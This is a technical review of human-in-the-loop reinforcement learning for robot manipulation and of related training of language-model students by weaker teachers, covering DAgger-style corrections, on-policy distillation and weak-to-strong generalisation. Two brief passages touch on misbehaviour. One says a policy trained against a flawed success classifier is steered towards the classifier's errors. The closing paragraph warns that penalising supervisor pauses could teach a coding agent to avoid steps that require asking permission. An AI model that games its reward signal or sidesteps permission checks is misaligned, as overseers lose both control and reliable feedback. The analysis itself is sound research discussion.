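In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe HIL-SERL, the system that most later work builds on. It appeared in *Science Robotics* in 2025. Two of the team had also worked on RLIF, and HIL-SERL keeps RLIF's training method, RLPD, but replaces the penalty for interventions with a reward for success:

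1. The operator steers the arm by remote control to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier learns to tell them apart from the camera images. From then on it supplies the reward, which is positive when the task is complete and zero otherwise.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises, and the operator takes over when it gets stuck or heads for a state it could not recover from. The operator's steps go into the demonstration buffer and also into a general buffer. The robot's own steps go only into the general one.
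4. RLPD draws half of every training batch from each buffer and updates the policy.

If the operator controls a tenth of the steps, human actions make up 55 per cent of each batch. But RLPD uses them to estimate which actions lead to success, rather than training the policy to copy them.

Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly making long interventions that complete the task for the robot. These make the value function's estimates too high, especially early in training, probably because the estimates reflect successes that the robot cannot yet achieve alone.

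HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of twelve tasks. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the slowest, threading a timing belt over pulleys, took 6. With the same number of episodes and a similar number of interventions, HG-DAgger averaged 54 per cent success on the ten tasks where the team ran it. The HIL-SERL policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt against 9.6 for the imitation policies, because discounting makes a later success worth less.

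HG-DAgger had no access to the success classifier, so its deficit reflects missing information as well as a different algorithm.

The reward was not enough by itself either, since a learner without demonstrations or corrections never succeeded on any of three tasks. With 200 demonstrations but still no corrections, it inserted a memory card in 48 per cent of attempts, never assembled a car dashboard, and flipped an object in a pan every time. On the two tasks that required precision, the card and the dashboard, the robot evidently also needed correcting when it went wrong.

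An older method called DAPG learns from the reward but still pulls the policy towards the human's demonstrations. It scored 8, 18 and 72 per cent on the same three tasks, compared with 12, 35 and 46 per cent for plain cloning.

### Staying close only where the human is consistent

Pulling the learner towards human actions speeds up early training and can hold it back later. In SiLRI, Zhao and colleagues vary the strength of the pull from state to state. They fit a model to the demonstrations and corrections that gives, for each state s, the average human action β(s) and its standard deviation σ(s). The learner then has to solve

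maximise J(π), subject to ‖π(s) − β(s)‖ ≤ κσ(s) in every state s.

The left side of the constraint is the distance between the learner's action and the average human action, and κ sets how much distance is acceptable. People move in much the same way when they pick up the Chinese knot, so σ is small and the learner has to stay close to that average. Near the hook their movements vary more, so the learner has more freedom to follow its own value function.

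To enforce the constraint, SiLRI uses a multiplier λ(s), a weight of zero or more that a separate network sets for each state. The policy minimises the average of

[ −Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s)·‖π(s) − β(s)‖² ] / (λ(s) + 1).

With λ = 3, imitation gets three quarters of the weight. With λ = 0.3, it gets slightly less than a quarter. The multiplier network minimises the average of

−λ(s)·( ‖π(s) − β(s)‖² − κσ(s) − c ),

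which raises λ wherever the learner strays beyond the tolerance and lowers it towards zero elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues set κ to 6 and c to 0.1, and they make this network learn a hundred times more slowly than the others so that λ does not run away. On a cabinet-opening task, the average λ quickly rose above 1 and later settled at around 0.3.

The last formula squares the distance and adds a margin, so it does not quite enforce the original constraint. Even where people's actions never vary, the learner's action may differ from theirs by √0.1, or about 0.32, where each component of an action ranges from −1 to 1.

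That margin matters because a supervisor can be consistently wrong. SiLRI lets the learner depart from the supervisor's actions where σ is large, as it is when the supervisor's hand wavers over the last few millimetres. But if the supervisor always brings the peg in at the same tilt, σ is small and SiLRI treats the tilt as reliable guidance. The learner can then straighten the peg only if the change fits within the margin or has a high enough estimated value to outweigh the pull toward the supervisor's action.

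Zhao and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for success and −0.05 for every other step. They compared SiLRI with HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and ConRFT, which fine-tunes a pretrained model using the reward and a fixed amount of imitation. Each policy then had 15 attempts at each of four tasks, and another 15 in which someone moved the object partway through. The table gives the success rate without and then with this disturbance:

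| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a bin | 93%, 7% | 93%, 33% | 100%, 47% | 100%, 93% |
| Push a T-shaped block | 53%, 27% | 27%, 20% | 47%, 27% | 67%, 47% |
| Hang a knot | 53%, 27% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 53% |
| Pick up a spoon | 87%, 27% | 47%, 27% | 87%, 60% | 87%, 80% |

During training on the knot, where HG-DAgger fell to 40 per cent, SiLRI held a 100 per cent success rate after an hour. HG-DAgger was again the only method without the reward. But HIL-SERL and ConRFT, which had the reward but too little imitation, did worse than HG-DAgger in the time available and never hung the knot unaided. Zhao and colleagues blame this on how much space the robot had to explore. Their objects could be moved by up to 30 cm along each axis, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work, and the gripper could turn freely.

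On the bin task, SiLRI without its imitation term took about 13 minutes longer to reach a similar success rate. With a constant multiplier of 0.5 instead of the varying one, it learned as fast as the full method but got worse as more suboptimal corrections came in. This is the most direct evidence that SiLRI reduces the harm from weak corrections, though it comes from one task.

SiLRI still trains one part of the policy, the gripper control, only by cloning the human. When someone moved the knot, most of the failures happened because the gripper did not close.

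### A bonus for trying what the human did

In Q-OIL, Teegavarapu and colleagues add a small bonus b to the reward for every step the supervisor controls, which makes the supervisor's actions look more attractive.

With an ordinary value function, this bonus would also reward mistakes. Suppose the robot jams the peg, the supervisor spends ten steps freeing it, and each of those steps earns a bonus of 0.1. Once the learner can repeat those ten actions, their discounted bonuses add about 0.95 to the value of jamming the peg. Inserting the peg earns 1, so the learner would have a strong incentive to jam it and free it before inserting it.

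Q-OIL prevents this with two value functions, or *critics*. For each recorded step from s to s′, they move towards these targets:

- Q_task(s, a) moves towards r + γQ_task(s′, a′).
- Q_opt(s, a) moves towards r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′), where b is zero on the robot's own steps.

Here r is the task reward and a′ is the action the current policy would take in s′. The policy favours actions with a high Q_opt, and a cloning term with a weight of 0.1 also pulls it towards the corrections. Since both targets use Q_task for the future, the bonus affects only the corrected step, and the policy gains nothing by jamming. RLIF's penalty must spread back to the actions that led to a takeover, but a bonus for the correction should not, because it would encourage those actions.

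In simulation, Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the bonus b from 0.01 to 0.5. Q-OIL's success rate stayed stable, but a version with a single critic got worse as b grew.

They argue that the bonus disappears by itself as interventions become rarer. But for any one action, whether it disappears depends on how often the robot has also taken that action unaided. If only the supervisor ever took it, Q_opt stays too high by b. The simulations used a bonus of 0.025, which near the goal outweighs the value lost by wasting two steps. A poor correction can therefore have a small but lasting influence.

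In the hardest test, two robot arms had to pick up a bottle, stretch the side pocket of a backpack and put the bottle in. The team started with a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They fine-tuned it on 25 demonstrations, froze it and trained a small policy to adjust its actions. Q-OIL completed the task in 15 of 30 attempts and its baseline in none. In a second task, pouring coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the baseline in three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

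The baseline also received the task reward and cloned the corrections. It amounts to Q-OIL with b = 0, so the difference on the bag task can't come from the reward. It may partly come from luck in training, since the team seems to have trained each method only once. The supervisor also controlled fewer of the steps on the bag task with Q-OIL, 18 per cent compared with 25 per cent for the baseline.

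When Teegavarapu and colleagues simulated supervisors at four skill levels, with success rates from about 50 to 100 per cent, Q-OIL still performed better with more skilled supervisors. Its lead was largest with the weakest supervisors, and HG-DAgger was competitive when corrections were perfect.

### Allowing for erratic timing

SiLRI and Q-OIL deal with poor corrections, whereas Zhang and colleagues designed GAINS for supervisors who step in at inconsistent moments. GAINS keeps RLIF's penalty of −1 for the step before a takeover and adds a reward of 10 for success. In simulation, it also adds a penalty of −1 for breaking a safety rule.

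Because the timing varies, the same action in the same state may lead to a penalty on one attempt and success on another. An ordinary value function estimates only the average return. GAINS uses two critics that each predict 25 quantiles, which are points spread across the range of possible returns. It drops the highest predictions when it computes training targets, to reduce overestimates.

While the robot explores, GAINS samples several actions from the policy and picks the one with the highest average return over its lower quantiles. Suppose one action returns 10 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, while another always returns 5. The first action has the higher overall average, 5.6 compared with 5, but its average over the worse half of outcomes is only 1.2, so GAINS picks the second.

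The main result comes from a simulated task in which the robot pushes three boxes to their targets. GAINS succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts, RLIF in 50 and HIL-SERL in 27. Zhang and colleagues gave RLIF the success reward and safety penalty for this comparison, so a missing reward doesn't explain why it scored below GAINS. RLIF's lead over HIL-SERL suggests that the timing of takeovers is informative even when the learner has a reward.

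The test provides little evidence about weak corrections, because its corrections came from a trained program, as in the cabinet task. For the boxes, Zhang and colleagues had trained that program with GAINS itself. On two easier tasks, a method that imitates actions with high estimated value did as well as GAINS, probably because the corrections were reliable.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from handling erratic timing. Success fell clearly when the team replaced the quantiles with a single value, and by 13 points when they removed the cautious choice of actions, but they did not vary how erratic the timing was. Returns can also vary for other reasons, such as a box that slides unpredictably, and GAINS does not distinguish between these causes.

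In two real-robot tasks, picking up a spoon and plugging in a USB connector, people decided when to intervene and made the corrections. GAINS reached over 90 per cent success within 35 to 60 minutes and needed fewer steps per attempt than the human demonstrations.

The comparisons look different once we separate baselines that had a task reward from those that did not:

| Task | Method | Success | Baseline | Success | Did the baseline have the reward? |
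|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten robot tasks | HIL-SERL | 100% | HG-DAgger | 54% | No |
| Hanging a knot | SiLRI | 100% | HG-DAgger | 53% | No |
| Hanging a knot | SiLRI | 100% | HIL-SERL | 0% | Yes |
| Bag assembly | Q-OIL | 50% | Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 0% | Yes |
| Arranging boxes | GAINS | 94% | RLIF with a reward | 50% | Yes |

The gaps are just as large when both methods have the reward. A reward marks which attempts succeeded, but with only an hour or two of practice, how the learner uses the human's help can determine whether it succeeds at all.

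### Large robot models

A robot that already succeeds fairly often needs less help to find success. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained a vision-language-action model at the company Physical Intelligence, starting from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. Their method, RECAP, then improves the model on a particular task:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and may take over to correct mistakes.
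2. A value function learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. The program compares each stretch of movement with this prediction. If the robot expected to need 100 more steps, and ten steps later it expects to need 85, it is five steps ahead of schedule.
4. The model trains on all the data by imitation, with an extra text input that marks each action's "advantage" as positive or negative. Afterwards the robot runs with this input set to positive.

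RECAP can therefore learn from poor attempts without copying them. But it always marks human corrections as positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that experts "always provide good corrective actions", but elsewhere they say that taking over is disruptive and that even experts vary in quality. If a correction wastes time, the model still learns it as a good example. During corrections, RECAP depends on the human's skill much as HG-DAgger does.

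The robot's own attempts can make up for some of this. Compared with training the same model on demonstrations alone, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved failures at making espresso and folding varied laundry. When folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of practice without corrections raised successes per hour by 50 per cent. In another test without corrections, a shirt counted as folded only if the collar faced up, which the starting policy often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

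HIL-SERL's learner never succeeded without demonstrations or corrections. The starting point probably explains the difference, because a model that already folds most shirts produces plenty of successes to learn from. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their exploration depends on random variation in the policy and on human interventions. They say this is reasonable only when the initial policy already acts sensibly.

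### Automating the supervisor

If the reward defines success, a program can take over much of the supervisor's work. In October 2026, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, added such a program to HIL-SERL. It chooses repeatedly between three controllers:

- the policy that the robot is learning,
- a controller that steers the gripper back to the path of a successful demonstration,
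- a scripted controller that locates the objects and carries out a plan for the task, such as reopening the gripper and trying a failed grasp again.

The program learns the value of each choice from the task reward minus a small penalty for using help. It also periodically withholds help to test what the policy can do alone, and lengthens these periods as the policy passes the tests.

Across five tasks, the resulting policies succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts, compared with 84 per cent for HIL-SERL. Human effort fell further, with people controlling 0.8 per cent of the training steps, compared with 54 per cent under HIL-SERL. Of two earlier automated systems, AutoSERL needed people for 14 per cent of the steps and succeeded in 74 per cent of attempts, while UniIntervene needed them for 19 per cent and succeeded in 84 per cent. All four methods used the same task rewards.

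The robot still received help on 56 per cent of the training steps, counting help from the automated controllers. On a ring-moving task, the learned policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent as its success rate rose from 0 to 88 per cent.

Lin and colleagues also removed parts of the system on the ring task and a towel-folding task. Without the scripted controller, the robot never succeeded at either, the same result as with no help at all. Without the controller that returns to the demonstrated path, it succeeded about half the time. An operator's unsteady hand matters little here, but someone has to write a script that can do the task reasonably well. Lin and colleagues did not test weaker scripts, so it is unclear how much the learner depends on the script's quality.

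### What a task reward costs

HIL-SERL's success classifiers usually exceed 95 per cent accuracy on test data, but even a small error rate per image can add up over an attempt. Suppose a classifier checks 100 images during a failed attempt and wrongly reports success on 1 per cent of them. If the errors were independent, 63 per cent of failed attempts would earn the reward. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower that figure, but reinforcement learning steers the policy towards whatever the classifier rewards, including its mistakes.

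Luo and colleagues therefore collect extra examples of the classifier's errors. Zhao and colleagues keep correcting the classifier during training by having an operator press a foot pedal when a label is wrong. This works only if the operator can recognise success. An operator who accepts a half-inserted memory card would teach the robot to stop there, however well the reinforcement learning works.

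The methods also take a lot of supervision. Zhao and colleagues note that even an unskilled operator can usually hang the knot after a few minutes of practice with the controls, while the robot needs at least an hour. For assembling cardboard boxes, Amin and colleagues collected 600 attempts without help and 360 with interventions in each of two rounds, and people labelled the outcomes.

Supervisors also need instructions. Zhao and colleagues ask operators to control the first three to five attempts completely. When the robot later strays badly, operators let it continue until time runs out, stepping in early only if it has gone wrong twice in the same place. After five failures in a row, they demonstrate the whole task again. These rules give the robot room to explore, but they would undermine a method like RLIF, which treats a takeover as a sign of a mistake, because operators let some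 serious mistakes pass and sometimes take over when the robot has made none.

Leaving a robot alone after it has strayed can also be dangerous. Zhao and colleagues confine the gripper to a fixed region, and HIL-SERL's controller limits how hard the arm can push. In GAINS's box task, removing the cautious choice of actions led to an average of 28 more safety violations during training. The simulated robot could learn from a penalty for each violation. Zhang and colleagues did not allow violations on the real robots, so the supervisor's takeovers were the only signal that an action was unsafe.

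## Do the same limits hold when language models learn from weaker teachers?

Language models also learn partly by imitation. A developer often trains one model, the *student*, on text that another model, the *teacher*, wrote or scored. A student that closely copies a weaker teacher tends to end up near the teacher's level, as a robot does. But a large student may already have abilities its teacher lacks, and a limited amount of imitation can bring them out.

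### How the methods correspond

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy gives a probability for each possible token. For an agent that edits code or runs commands, treating a whole turn as one action is often easier. The state then also includes what the computer returned.

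*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the student to make the tokens of written answers as probable as possible. This is behavioural cloning, and it causes the same covariate shift, because the student later has to continue its own text, including its mistakes.

*On-policy distillation*, the subject of *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), addresses this problem much as DAgger does. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes how probable it would have made each token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* names DAgger as an inspiration. Each token a in state s gets the score

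log π_teacher(a|s) − log π_student(a|s),

and training makes tokens with high scores more probable. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the score is log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write all three methods as versions of one objective, which differ as follows:

| Method | Who produces the states | Who produces the actions | Weight of each action |
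|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Teacher | Teacher | 1 |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Student | The score above |
| DAgger | Student and teacher | Teacher | 1 |

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's actions instead of supplying its own. These scores come from the teacher's own policy, rather than from a separate skill at judging like that of the supervisor with the unsteady hand. A teacher with a bad habit therefore gives high scores to the same habit in its student. As with DAgger, even perfect training would leave the student with the teacher's suboptimality gap.

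The main difference from robotics is what the learner knows beforehand. Most of the robot policies in earlier sections learned their task from the expert's data. A pretrained language model has already learned from a huge amount of text, much of it written by people who know more than the teacher.

### Expert corrections for coding agents

Two recent studies apply DAgger's idea to agents that fix software bugs. Both test their agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. An agent solves a problem if its changes pass the project's tests.

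In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let the student start each attempt. At a random turn between 0 and 30, an expert model takes over and finishes the attempt. The student then trains on the expert's turns, but only from attempts that passed the tests. The method resembles HG-DAgger, except that takeovers are random and attempts are filtered by task success.

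Lauffer and colleagues' larger student had 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and the expert was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student solved 31.2 per cent of the problems at first. Training it on 3,000 full expert attempts raised this to 36.0 per cent. Training it instead on 2,000 full attempts and 961 corrected ones raised it to 40.0 per cent. When they also trained it on its own turns from the corrected attempts, nearly all the gain disappeared, even though those attempts had succeeded.

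Claude, the expert, was clearly better than the student on the training problems. Attempts that Claude finished succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for attempts the student made alone. In a second experiment, a student with 7 billion parameters improved from 13.3 to 17 per cent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of problems that is easier to run. Its expert scored about 28 per cent, so most of the imitation gap remained.

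Li and colleagues stay closer to the original DAgger, in the variant where the expert acts on a shrinking fraction of the steps. The teacher's share of the turns starts at 100 per cent and falls to 60 per cent over five rounds, so the student never controls most of an attempt. The success rates on SWE-bench Verified were:

| Student | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | On-policy distillation | DAgger-style training |
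|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 11.2% | 22.9% | 23.4% | 27.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 7.7% | 23.4% | 26.2% | 29.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning used only 684 attempts, far fewer than the other two methods could use. Even when Li and colleagues matched the amount of data, the smaller student did better with DAgger-style training than with supervised fine-tuning, solving 26 of 100 problems compared with 19. On-policy distillation started slowly, probably because an untrained student soon gets lost and the teacher then scores hopeless attempts.

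The teacher was a coding model with 30 billion parameters. Those 684 attempts were its successes on 2,338 training problems, which suggests a success rate of about 29 per cent. After DAgger-style training, the students solved 17 and 19 of 100 held-out problems from the same collection. As with Lauffer and colleagues' smaller student, interaction reduced the imitation gap, but the students apparently still performed worse than their teacher. Neither study tests what happens when the expert is worse than the student could become.

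### Students with smaller teachers

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, and Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, do test this. In both studies the teacher was a smaller model that had already trained on the task with a reward. It therefore started ahead of the student, but had less capacity to improve. The average scores with plain on-policy distillation were:

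| Study and task | Student before | Smaller teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, mathematics | 26.0 | 38.7 | 39.4 |
| Park and colleagues, logic and number puzzles | 5.0 | 44.7 | 42.8 |
| Park and colleagues, programming | 27.7 | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| Park and colleagues, visual tool use | 54.8 | 67.7 | 65.6 |
| Yu and colleagues, mathematics | 17.0 | 48.8 | 46.5 |
| Yu and colleagues, programming | 57.6 | 61.5 | 58.7 |

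The student finishes within about three points of the teacher in every row. Park and colleagues average scores measured at five times during training, so their figures also reflect how fast the student learned, but the learning curves level off near the teacher's score.

The students did much better when Park and colleagues added a reward for correct answers and used the teacher only to speed up learning. The mathematics score rose to 51.9 and the puzzle score to 55.2. On one type of puzzle, a teacher that scored 29 per cent helped a student reach about 88 per cent. Better teachers generally made learning faster, but the reward determined the goal of training.

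A teacher can also make a student worse. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) describes students with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on a mix of real text and a teacher's predictions. With a teacher of 8 billion parameters, the student's error at predicting text, measured as *perplexity*, fell by up to 9 per cent. A teacher of 0.5 billion parameters made the student worse once the teacher's predictions had more than about a fifth of the weight in training. When the student learned from that teacher alone, its perplexity was up to 18 per cent higher than without a teacher.

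Teachers with higher benchmark scores did not reliably produce better students in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), which compares students trained on different teachers' successful attempts at the same set of computer tasks, with 8,100 attempts per teacher. Similarly, the robot demonstrations all completed the task but differed greatly in how well a policy could learn from them.

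In on-policy distillation, how well a teacher judges the student's answers seems to matter more than the teacher's own test score. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares four teachers of varying ability and concludes that a good teacher gives scores that separate the student's correct answers from its incorrect ones. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that it also helps if the teacher and student reason in similar ways. Of two teachers with roughly equal test scores, the better teacher was the one whose likely tokens overlapped more with the student's.

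If the student and teacher differ too much, the student may write text the teacher would never write, and the teacher's scores become unreliable. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that the mismatch can grow as answers get longer. For mismatched pairs, students learned more from a fixed set of answers they had written before training than from new answers they wrote during training. DAgger has a similar weakness when a learner keeps reaching states where its expert is unreliable.

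Some faults pass directly from teacher to student. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) finds that, in models that answer questions about images, on-policy distillation transmits a teacher's tendency to keep writing without ever giving an answer. Five variants of the method failed to correct this. A student that had learned through supervised fine-tuning to finish its answers lost that improvement during distillation.

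### Weak-to-strong generalisation

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether a strong model could learn from a much weaker one and still outperform it. They wanted an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels for a task, then let it label new examples.
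2. Train a large pretrained model on those labels, errors included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do.

They summarised the result as the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the student trained on its labels 70 per cent, and the copy trained on correct labels 80 per cent. The PGR is then (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5, so the student has closed half the gap between its teacher and the copy. A PGR of 0 means the student only matches its teacher. By this measure, Yu and colleagues' distilled mathematics student has a negative PGR, since it scored 46.5 and its teacher scored 48.8.

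Burns and colleagues found positive PGRs in nearly every setting. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap.

A clone can beat a noisy demonstrator by averaging out random errors, but a small model's errors are partly systematic, so averaging doesn't fully explain how a large model trained on its labels can outperform it. Burns and colleagues suggest that some of these errors are hard for the large model to fit. In their account, it already represents the right distinction from pretraining, and the weak labels mostly identify the task. In their experiments, larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did.

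The students still copied some mistakes. When the student was much larger than its teacher, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student fitted the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues reduced this overfitting by adding a loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the label. The median PGR on language tasks rose from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent for the weakest teacher and strongest student. The loss relies on the student's prior knowledge, much as RIFT relies on its prior policy, and would presumably reinforce the student's own errors too.

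*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that larger students beat smaller teachers only when training text was limited. With enough text, the student's error rose again until it matched the teacher's. Pure imitation should produce this result, because a larger student can represent the smaller teacher's policy and will learn it given enough data. More data therefore helps a student when its teacher is better but can eventually hurt it when the teacher is worse.

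Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for simple models that a student can surpass its teacher through several mechanisms. In one, the student learns the task's easy features from the teacher and draws the hard ones from its own pretraining. This works only if pretraining covered the hard features.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) finds a related limit in small models trained by on-policy distillation. Distillation made a single attempt more likely to succeed, but this success rate never reached the model's chance, before training, of succeeding at least once in many attempts. The gains came from problems that the model could already solve some of the time. Distillation may make a model much more reliable on a problem it used to solve once in ten tries, but it seems to help with few problems that the model could not solve at all.

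Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may be too favourable. Their large models had been pretrained on text by people who perform these tasks well, so the right answers were already familiar. A model that has to go beyond anything people have written might be harder to steer with weak labels.

### Learning from the difference between two weak models

A weak model can still show a student which way to improve. Yu and colleagues compare two small models, one better than the other, and add the difference to the student's original version:

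new target = student's original scores + α × (better model's scores − worse model's scores).

These scores, called *logits*, determine the token probabilities, and α sets the size of the change. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one correct and one wrong. The student scores the correct token 1 higher than the wrong one, which gives the correct token a probability of 73 per cent. A small model scores the correct token 1 lower than the wrong one before training on the task, and scores both equally afterwards. Imitating the trained small model would lower the student's probability for the correct token to 50 per cent. Adding the small model's improvement, with α = 1, increases the difference between the student's two scores to 2 and raises that probability to 88 per cent.

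In mathematics, this method raised the student's score to 51.8, above the teacher's 48.8. In programming, the student reached 60.9, still slightly below the teacher's 61.5. The method helped even when both small models were worse than the student and had received no extra training for the task, raising the mathematics score from 17.0 to 23.0.

Someone still has to know which of the two models is better, and the difference between them has to point in a direction that helps the student. As with the earlier methods that learn from ranked demonstrations, success depends more on comparing the weak models correctly than on how well they act. Yu and colleagues also found that a very large α usually made results worse.

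### Has anyone trained agents on interruptions?

RLIF trains robots on a supervisor's decision to interrupt, but no published study seems to have done this for language-model agents. Lauffer and colleagues' takeovers happen at random turns, so their timing doesn't reflect any judgement about the student. The closest work, *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026), instead trains the supervisor, a model that watches a coding agent and decides before each action whether to let it proceed, give feedback or pause to ask a person. The supervisor's training labels are based on how the attempt turned out, including whether the agent could have recovered alone.

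Two other studies have similar titles but different aims. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) is about when one model should interrupt another's message. *UOPD* (2026) adds interventions to the distillation of multi-turn agents, but bases them on uncertainty.

Applying RLIF's reward to a coding agent would need some care, because a supervisor may pause the agent when it needs a password or permission as well as when it has made a mistake. Penalising the step before every pause would treat these cases alike, and could teach the agent to avoid actions that require it to ask first.
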